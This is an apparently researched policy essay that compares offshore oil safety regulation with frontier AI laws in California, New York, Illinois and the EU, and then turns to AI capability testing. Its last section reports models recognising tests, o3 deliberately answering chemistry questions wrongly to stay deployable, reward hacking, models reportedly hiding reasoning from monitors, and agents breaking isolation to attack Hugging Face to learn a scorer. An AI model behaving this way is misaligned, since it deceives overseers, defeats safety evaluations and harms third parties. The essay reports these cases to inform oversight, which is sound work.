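According to Drilling Contractor (2007), a trade magazine, the US regulator recorded 39 blowouts during the drilling of 15,077 wells over 15 years, or 2.6 per 1,000 wells, excluding blowouts during production and later work on wells. This rate is a quarter below BOEM's drilling rate for the Gulf, while BOEM's North Sea rate is only 13 per cent below its Gulf rate. Differences in definitions and years can evidently matter more than the difference between the regions.

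Blowout trends don't settle the question either. Blowouts in the Gulf fell between 2008 and 2012 while the British trend was upward, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Evaluating offshore drilling risks*. The Gulf's total was still much higher because it had more activity.

Holand and Kleiner, in *Comparison between Kick Occurrences in the Gulf of Mexico and Offshore Norway*, found that kicks were more frequent in the Gulf and considered both natural and human causes. They thought the two areas could be compared because their regulatory regimes and reporting requirements were similar. But if the regimes are that similar, the difference in kicks is hard to attribute to the form of regulation.

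Counts of breaches are even harder to compare. In 2016 BSEE carried out 20,000 inspections and issued nearly 2,400 notices, or about one for every eight inspections. In 2015 HSE found more than 750 failures to comply in 135 planned inspections and 92 investigations, or over three per inspection or investigation, but issued only 35 enforcement notices. The British teams may find more because their visits last days instead of hours. They settle most problems without a notice.

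### Change over time

Comparing a country's record before and after a reform avoids some of these difficulties. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, examined oil and gas leaks in British waters from 1995 to 2011. After allowing for the type, age, location and water depth of the installations, they found that leaks fell by 3.2 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the period. They took this as support for the safety case regime that followed Piper Alpha.

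Acheampong and colleagues' data, like the figures Wilkinson cited, start after the regime did, and they had no comparison group. When they added the oil price to their model, the downward trend shrank to under 1 per cent a year and was no longer statistically significant. When they also added production, the estimated trend became slightly upward, but this was not significant either. Oil prices rose over much of the period, so the model may be unable to separate their effect from the passage of time.

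Norway's regulator estimated that the risk of a major accident had fallen by about half in a decade. Officials, companies and unions from Britain and Norway told the National Academies that management duties had reduced the risk, but acknowledged that the effect was hard to measure.

Reforms also tend to follow accidents, which can make them look more effective than they are. Bennear's *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (2015) found that all three countries were converging on a mix of strict liability, detailed rules and management duties, and that accidents in their own waters had largely determined when they adopted each element. Operators are likely to take more care after a disaster whatever the law says, and an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one, so the new form of regulation may get credit for improvements it did not cause.

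The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* concluded that there is a lack of systematic research on how well the different types of regulation work, and that claims about their advantages are too often anecdotal. This lack of evidence favours existing regulation. Hopkins (2013) pointed out that US agencies must justify new regulations by cost-benefit analysis as far as possible, so advocates of safety cases bear the burden of proof. Nobody has to produce the same evidence for the detailed rules that safety cases would supplement.

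### American management systems after 2010

The US offshore regulator proposed mandatory safety management programmes in 2006, four years before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Its incident investigations and inspection records suggested that detailed rules did not ensure good communication between operators and contractors, systematic analysis of hazards or rigorous maintenance. It issued the rule six months after the blowout.

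Duke University researchers described this rule as based on safety case regulation in other countries. It borrows the risk analysis but does not require an argument that needs the regulator's acceptance. A separate new rule added more detailed drilling requirements.

At first, operators could audit their own programmes. BSEE found that operators seemed more interested in documenting the programmes than in applying them, and tended to adopt standard ones instead of fitting them to their own operations. The requirement was easy to meet on paper because operators both wrote and judged their own programmes.

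BSEE then required operators to use outside auditors. It could not accredit the auditors itself, so it gave the job to the Center for Offshore Safety, which belongs to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. This is better than letting operators audit themselves, but because the industry runs the accreditation, it is well short of review by people with no stake in the result.

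A fall in accidents since 2010 would not show whether the management rule works, because Congress also doubled the regulator's budget and the detailed rules became stricter. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) reported important improvements in collecting safety data, but found that most trends covered only short periods and companies' reporting was incomplete.

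### The Norwegian audit

In Norway, an operator must get the regulator's consent before it starts using a platform. Its application resembles a safety case. *The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the PSA's follow-up* (2019) examined how the regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), had supervised the industry, mainly from 2013 to 2017, and studied four cases in detail.

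One was Goliat, a platform run by the Italian company Eni. The PSA repeatedly found problems there between 2012 and 2017, including poor control of things that could ignite gas. In January 2016 it allowed Eni to start operating on condition that Eni and its partner, Equinor, could document that they had met specific requirements. The PSA relied on a presentation at a meeting and did not check the platform.

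As another safeguard, Norway requires the other companies that share a production licence to make sure that the operator follows the law, as the Norwegian government's *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry* explains. Equinor reviewed Goliat and reported great uncertainty about the work still needed to control ignition sources. Its report became available after the PSA had given consent, and the PSA never asked for it. In September 2017 the PSA received a report of concern about the electrical system. It investigated and ordered Eni to stop production, about a year and a half after the platform entered service.

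The auditors found that companies at Goliat and at Mongstad, an onshore plant, had reported in writing that they had corrected breaches when they had not. At Mongstad, uncorrected breaches and cuts in maintenance spending contributed to a serious gas leak in 2016. The PSA knew about previous leaks and a maintenance backlog there, but when it audited the management system earlier that year, it did not check the plant's condition.

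Equinor also had five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 with many of the same underlying causes, despite orders from the PSA to learn from them. The PSA could impose fines but had never done so, and it suspended operations only once in the period.

The responsible minister objected that these were particularly demanding projects and did not represent the work of the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (PSA) as a whole. This is a fair objection to any estimate of how often operators make false claims. But the auditors replied that the PSA had followed these installations more closely than usual, so it seems unlikely that it checked other operators' claims more thoroughly. The auditors also thought the PSA generally handled incidents and reports of concern well. In *Report from the Auditor General* (2019), the PSA responded that it had already started work on most of the criticisms.

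That same year, the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Annual Report 2019* reported that its indicator of major-accident risk had reached its lowest level ever in 2018. Both findings could be correct, because an industry-wide indicator can improve while some operators make false claims that the regulator doesn't detect.

The audit is strong evidence against relying on the burden of proof alone. It is weaker evidence that detailed rules would have worked better, because an operator can also falsely claim to have corrected a breach of a detailed rule. A strict inspector with a checklist might have found the ignition sources at Goliat sooner, but only by inspecting the site. Under any form of regulation, the regulator has to verify the operator's corrections.

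### Combining the forms

The National Academies advised regulators to consider combining the forms. A combination helps less if the same dangerous operators get past every check.

Suppose a dangerous operator has a 50 per cent chance of passing the prescriptive rules, a 70 per cent chance of meeting the outcome metric and a 30 per cent chance of getting its safety case accepted. If the three results are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 10.5 per cent. If the results share a cause, the chance could be as high as 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the other two checks add nothing, because every dangerous operator with an accepted safety case also passes them.

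It takes only a few operators who can beat everything to lose much of the benefit. Suppose that one in five dangerous operators controls all the evidence and always passes. To keep the same overall rates, the rest must pass the rules 37.5 per cent of the time, the metric 62.5 per cent and the safety case 12.5 per cent. Even if their chances are independent, the total that pass all three is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.625 × 0.125 = 0.223

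That is 22 per cent, more than double the figure for full independence.

A combination can also do better than it would if its checks were independent. Regulators added safety cases and management duties to detailed rules partly to cover hazards that the rules missed. If reviewers concentrate on those hazards, the operators that pass the rules will be the most likely to fail the review, and fewer than 10.5 per cent will pass everything.

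Extra checks also lead the regulator to refuse more safe installations. If each check passes 90 per cent of the 80 safe installations, independently of the others, only about 58 will pass all three. The regulator would refuse about 22, compared with 8 under a single check.

Prescriptive rules and safety cases are probably the most independent pair, if inspectors check the equipment on site and different specialists review the safety case. An operator then has to get past people who look for different things. The two are less independent when the safety case relies on the same technical standard as the rule. The National Academies observed that operators often promise to follow industry standards as their argument that they have controlled a risk. For example, HSE accepts an American Petroleum Institute standard on blowout prevention as support for a safety case, and US rules require operators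 to meet the same standard. A mistake in that standard would weaken both checks.

Inspectors enforcing rules look at equipment and self-reported metrics count events, but both can fail together if the regulator uses the metric to decide where to send inspectors. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant got less attention because of its good ratings. BSEE has tested a programme that would inspect platforms more often if they had many reported incidents. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of inspectors, but an operator that hides its incidents would also get fewer visits. The regulator could reduce the problem by choosing some platforms to inspect at random.

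Self-reported metrics and safety cases are the weakest combination because the operator supplies the evidence for both. Safety cases also often cite a clean record as evidence, as with the belief that the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. If the operator leaves leaks out of its count, the safety case will also underestimate them. The two checks are more independent if the metric counts events that outsiders can see.

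A shortage of regulatory staff can make all three forms easier to game, since an overworked agency will accept a maintenance log, a leak count or a safety case without checking it. Delegating the checks to the regulated company can have the same effect. Boeing's staff did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the FAA, so another requirement would not necessarily have added an independent check.

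The operator has much less control over evidence from workers, partner companies and unannounced visits. At Goliat, Equinor's review and the report of concern both pointed to the hazard that Eni's assurances had hidden. The PSA could have obtained Equinor's review just by asking for it, more than a year before it stopped production.

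## Frontier AI laws sorted by regulatory form

Eni could mislead Norway's regulator about its work at Goliat, but it could not choose the standard the platform had to meet. American state laws on frontier AI give developers more freedom, because they require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety standard.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how their developers can comply. In September 2026, six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

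The table sorts the main duties by form and gives one way to satisfy each while risk stays high.

| Duty | Where | Form | A way to comply while risk stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California, New York, Illinois | Management duty, with limits that the developer sets | Promise little, or use vague terms |
| Publish a report with each new model | California, New York, Illinois | Prescriptive rule about disclosure | Summarise accurately the few tests that a weak framework calls for |
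| Report critical safety incidents | California, New York, Illinois | Prescriptive rule that produces outcome data | Have near misses that fall outside the definition |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Illinois, from 2028 | Prescriptive rule that supports the management duty | Follow a weak framework faithfully |
| Justify in a model report why the risks are acceptable | EU code of practice | Close to a safety case | Build the argument on favourable tests |
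| Adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | White House accord | Voluntary management commitment | Set up the committee and change nothing else |

None of these instruments uses an outcome metric to decide whether a developer complies. The state laws contain figures for harm, but only to define which dangers a developer has to plan for. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of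 its developer or user.

The statute does not limit how likely such a disaster may be. A developer could run a 1-in-100 yearly risk of one without breaking the law, provided it followed its own framework for handling the risk and did not mislead anyone about it. The definition also covers only single incidents, so a model that carried out 40 unrelated thefts of $100 million each would cause $4 billion of losses without meeting it.

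### Computation and revenue thresholds

All three state laws apply to developers of a "frontier model", a broadly capable model that takes more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. This threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Suppose that in 2026 it takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, and that better methods halve the requirement every year (both figures are invented). By 2027 a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and fall outside these laws without having to game them. The largest companies would probably stay covered, because they tend to use more computation as methods improve, but the companies behind them might not.

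The laws block the most obvious way to game the threshold, splitting up the training, by counting computation from both the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. They don't expressly count the computation a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, so a developer could argue that a capable small model falls below the threshold.

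By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation, and at Fukushima a better estimate was not enough to prompt action.

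The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold little could train a very capable model and have to provide only a basic report and report incidents. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that it might need to legislate again. New York first defined large developers by their computation. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure.

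### A standard that the developer writes

California requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists in full. They include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it decides to release a model, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" these subjects. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is slightly stricter and requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them.

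This is management-based regulation, like the American offshore rule that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. But offshore operators must also follow detailed drilling rules, so they still have a standard to meet if their management programme is poor. The state AI laws don't back up the framework with detailed safety rules. If a developer sets its threshold for biological weapons at "a model that lets an untrained person produce a weapon without any other help", then a model that gives a trained chemist most of the missing steps may need no safeguards.

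A developer that breaks its own framework then commits a violation. This makes its promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer makes 40 specific promises, such as testing each model for help with cyberattacks every three months, and has a 2 per cent chance of missing each one in a given year. If the misses are independent, it has a 55 per cent chance of breaking at least one that year. A rival with 10 promises, equally likely to miss each one, has an 18 per cent chance. The rival could reduce its risk further by promising only to run "appropriate" tests, since a breach would be hard to prove.

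A British offshore operator is also bound by its own safety case, but the regulator, HSE, can refuse a safety case if its commitments are too weak. The state laws' framework provisions do not require an official to approve a framework before the developer releases a model under it.

The penalties may be too small to influence developers much. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York and Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's original figures were $10 million and $30 million.

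Supporters of these laws can reply that publication is itself a substantial check, because researchers, journalists and rival companies can read a weak framework and criticise it. Only the government and the operator can do this with a British offshore safety case. The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and those of California and Illinois protect employees who report a serious danger. SB 53's protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out an engineer in another team who notices a problem. These are real advantages over a private document, but the laws still leave the judgement to the public, an approach the law firm Akerman summed up as "buyer beware". The advantages help most when a framework is obviously poor, and less when its weakness lies in a technical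 threshold that few outsiders can judge.

The reports that accompany new models have a similar limit. A large developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and comply. If its framework called for one test and it ran four, it might publish only the required one. It is unclear whether this would breach the ban on misleading statements, because the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

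Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The default is every three months, but California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule. In New York, the regulator must agree to any change, and its current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

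A company can also change a standard it wrote itself just when the standard starts to constrain it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, added published risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work but dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

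There is a serious argument for this change. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the most capable models will come from companies that care less about safety, and the pause may not lower overall risk. Anthropic also made the change openly, so it isn't paper safety. But the new condition is much harder to check, because an auditor can examine a company's own safeguards but can't judge its lead without knowing what rivals have not yet released. The condition is also least likely to apply when competition is closest, which is when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

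The scaling policy is voluntary, and Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with California's law. If a developer made the same change in its statutory framework, SB 53 would require it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it could release a model before explaining the change. At Fukushima, a fixed limit allowed the operator to postpone action. Self-written limits create the opposite problem, because developers can move limits they find inconvenient.

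### What the Illinois audit adds

Neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks, according to Akerman. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers in those states describe their own commitments to use third parties. Illinois' SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires an independent audit of frontier AI developers, which no other state required at the time.

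Illinois's signed act requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

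These conditions would have prevented some of the failures described earlier. A lead auditor has to sign the report and state what information the auditors reviewed, which would have made it harder for QinetiQ to sign off the Nimrod safety case without reading it. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and may not rehire a strict one.

The bigger limitation is the audit's scope. An engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and reports, and to assess its internal controls in detail. The auditor does not have to judge whether the developer's danger thresholds are low enough or its safeguards would work. A developer that follows a weak framework perfectly could therefore get a clean report. Haddon-Cave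 found the same fault in military safety cases, which auditors checked for process only.

Restricted access could also limit the audit. Under that version the auditor must receive all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Developers have good reason for these restrictions, since a leak could help someone steal a model. But an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare a claim on one page with a test result on another.

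The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, so a signatory that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would break no law.

### Incident reports as outcome data

Incident reporting could give regulators data on precursors to accidents, as Norway's offshore survey does with gas leaks. However, SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that have already caused harm. It includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control, if either results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If thieves copied a frontier model but nobody had yet been hurt, the developer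 would not have to report the theft under this definition.

The fourth category is closer to a precursor. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This exception makes sense because developers would otherwise have a reason to stop running such tests. But the developer decides whether an episode happened inside such a test and whether it demonstrated increased risk, much as an oil platform's staff decide whether a leak is a "seep".

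California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, and that period also starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Illinois uses the reasonable-belief test too. In New York and Illinois, a developer therefore cannot delay its report simply by putting off the decision about whether to call the event an incident.

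The laws penalise a failure to report incidents but do not limit how many a developer can have. This is sensible, since a limit would punish the most honest developer. However, the public may never learn which developers have many incidents, because all three states keep incident reports out of public records and publish only anonymised, aggregated information. California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029.

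### The European model report

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are broad, and the code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Developers don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show compliance in another way.

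Signatories write a framework, as in the American states. They must also give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on each covered model before putting it on the market. The report must explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is much closer to a safety case than anything in the state laws, because a developer must explain why its test results make release acceptable, not just list its tests.

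The developer still defines what it considers acceptable and produces most of the evidence. The code calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Both exceptions are reasonable in a field with few experts. But the first, which resembles the "grandfathering" of aircraft designs, gives a developer a reason to describe a new model as a small change to an old one.

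The developer does not need the AI Office to accept the model report before releasing the model. The Commission can intervene afterwards and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These limits are far higher than in the United States. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation in California.

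### From principles to rules

The mixture of broad duties and details written by developers themselves resembles a proposal in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which came before most of these laws. The paper compared high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. It argued that rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better but are more expensive to enforce and leave developers less certain of what the law requires.

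They proposed that policymakers first require developers to follow high-level principles, with specific rules where enough is already known, and turn the principles into rules as knowledge improves. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently build regulators' capacity. The level of detail could differ between requirements, so a government might set strict rules for protecting model weights but keep a principle for deciding when a model is safe to release.

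Schuett and colleagues based this on seven assumptions, and accepted that anyone who disputes them might prefer more rules from the start:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
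- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The fourth and fifth create a difficulty for the first stage, because principles are easy to satisfy on paper if developers have a reason to cut corners and regulators know little. The proposal therefore depends on close oversight, new capacity, and regulators being better judges than rule-writers in practice. In the invented example of 100 installations, weak reviewers let through more danger than a plain checklist did.

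American states have so far adopted the flexibility without much of the oversight, and they haven't quite adopted the principles either. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a principle about safety itself, barring large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) records Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that this bill lacked "adequate specificity". The replacement text, which she signed in March 2026, sets transparency and reporting duties that include no such ban. A developer in New York must now describe its approach to catastrophic risk and follow that approach, and it can do both with a high-risk model.

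Europe is closer to what Schuett and colleagues proposed, because it has general duties in law, a detailed code beneath them and an office that can enforce both. But the duties applied for a year before the power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

The hardening stage has barely started. New York has the clearest route to it because its new office can issue regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's yearly review covers only the definitions of who and what its law applies to.

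Congress could close these routes. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a rewrite that would let more protective state laws survive. The full text had not appeared by the end of that month. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, as saying of a proposal to override state laws for three years that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". If he is right, a three-year freeze would prevent the gradual hardening that makes a principles-first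 approach defensible. For the industry, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association replies that companies need one consistent national standard and that differing state rules burden small firms most.

### Who could check a developer's claims

The bodies that might check these claims have very different powers.

| Body | Power over developers | Access to models and documents |
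|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek corrective measures; the Commission can fine | Compulsory |
| UK AI Security Institute | None in law | Whatever developers agree to |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No general power to inspect | Mainly voluntary agreements |
| California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | The Attorney General can sue | Published documents, incident reports, risk summaries, whistleblowers |
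| New York's DIGIT office | Can write regulations and impose daily fines for registration failures | Published documents, incident reports, risk summaries |
| Private auditors in Illinois | None; the developer hires them | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, under the developer's security rules |

The AI Office has the strongest legal position, but in 2025 it had only about 125 staff, who also worked on promoting AI and on the rest of the Act. The UK institute concentrates on testing and had more than 100 technical staff that year, a large number for any government. No British law requires developers to submit models to it before release, so a company that expects a bad result or is in a hurry can skip the test. The institute also has to keep developers willing to cooperate, which may make it cautious about publishing criticism. The American centre, part of the National Institute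 of Standards and Technology, has the same problem.

The European and British bodies have far fewer staff than the companies they examine. The FAA office that supervised Boeing's delegated staff was also outnumbered, and it missed what MCAS could do. AI regulators face a further difficulty because the product may change every few months, while an aircraft design stays in service for decades.

New York is building the most capacity of any state to oversee AI developers. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) sits in the Department of Financial Services, which has long regulated companies' cybersecurity. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General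 Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General has set up a unit to enforce the act and encouraged AI company employees to submit complaints. The centre could give the state its own view of whether a framework's thresholds make sense, which the Illinois auditors need not provide. Much will depend on whether developers let the centre test their models before release or only read their documents.

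Several governments are considering giving private auditors more official backing. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire to audit them. Virginia has told its officials to study the idea. Licensing would let the government remove an auditor that approved everything, which Illinois's rules on fees and financial interests do not allow. It would also be stronger than the American offshore arrangement, in which an industry body accredits the auditors. A federal licensing agency would need enough of its own experts to repeat some of the audits, and it would have to recruit them from the same small group of people that developers and auditors want to hire.

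## Frontier AI tests and the safety cases built on them

Officials and auditors who check a developer's claims will rely heavily on tests of its models. For the worst dangers, these are mostly capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a dangerous task such as breaking into a secured network. Unlike on most tests, a low score is the reassuring result, so careless testing works in the developer's favour. A team that gives the model few attempts, poor tools or a badly written prompt will find it less capable than a determined criminal would. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5 per cent of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but a criminal who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

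The model under test can also game the requirement. A fire barrier burns at the same rate whether or not anyone is timing it, but a language model may recognise from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It might then behave better than usual, fail on purpose, or look for a way to score well without doing the task.

This can happen without the developer knowing and without anything like malice in the model. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks, reinforces any behavior that earns the reward, including tricks that fool the grading program. Researchers call this "reward hacking".

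### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, with more than 180 test environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

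A regulator might well approve the training method on those figures alone, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models' awareness of being tested. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that covert actions became rarer when a model believed it was being tested and more common when it did not.

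One test closely resembled a regulatory threshold. o3 found a document stating that a model would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent on chemistry questions, and in some runs it reasoned that it should get enough of them wrong to stay below 50 per cent. The operator in the fuel-line example did much the same by running the pipe at 198 °C. The researchers had built the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how often models do this in ordinary tests, but it shows that a model can deliberately fail a capability evaluation without being told to.

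Developers now report the problem in system cards, the documents about testing that they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a preliminary assessment by Apollo Research. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but it saw so much evaluation awareness that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

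Researchers detect evaluation awareness largely by reading what a model writes as it reasons, a method that may not stay reliable. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models have concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. This is weak evidence, but if the report is right, a model that stops mentioning tests in its reasoning may still recognize them.

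Evaluation awareness can weaken even a good test. Suppose the invented 100 installations are now 100 AI models, 20 of them dangerous, and that a strong test passes 2 of the 20 along with 72 of the safe models. If 5 of the dangerous models recognise the test and deliberately underperform, all 5 pass as harmless, along with one or two of the other 15. The dangerous share of passes rises from under 3 per cent to about 8 per cent. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the same 5 would pass each time. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, these 5 would also tend to be the most capable of the 20.

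### Scores that depend on the marking

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, reports a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

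An invented example shows why the marking can matter so much. A model tries a 20-hour task ten times. It solves it honestly three times, passes by cheating four times, and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its time horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above 20 hours. Dropping the four cheating runs leaves three successes out of six, or 50 per cent, which puts the horizon at exactly 20 hours.

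METR did not consider its June figures robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The width of the range still matters for regulation, because a developer could quote the low figure to a safety reviewer and the high one to a customer, and defend both.

Tests can also reject honest work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and automated tests check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4 per cent, or about 82, had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which can raise their scores. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

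The two faults bias a safety case in opposite directions. Exposure to the answers makes a model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution. A marking program that rejects correct work makes it look less capable, and so safer, than it is. If the program rejects every correct answer on a sixth of the tasks, roughly the proportion in the audit, a model that can solve 60 per cent of the tasks will score 50 per cent, even if nobody cheats.

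In July 2026 a test itself caused harm. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 agents, copies of its models that act on their own, and believed it had isolated them from one another. According to METR's investigation the following month, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

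METR inferred this from the agents' messages and reasoning, so it isn't certain, but it fits with how reinforcement learning works. An agent that understands the scorer can earn marks on every task, while a stolen answer helps with only one. Operators who study what inspectors look at gain the same advantage. A developer that searches its logs only for copied answers would miss this kind of gaming.

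### The proposal for AI safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, was one of the first full arguments that AI developers should write safety cases. Developers already had safety frameworks, which set danger thresholds for all their models. A safety case would cover one particular model and would also have to justify the framework, including why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

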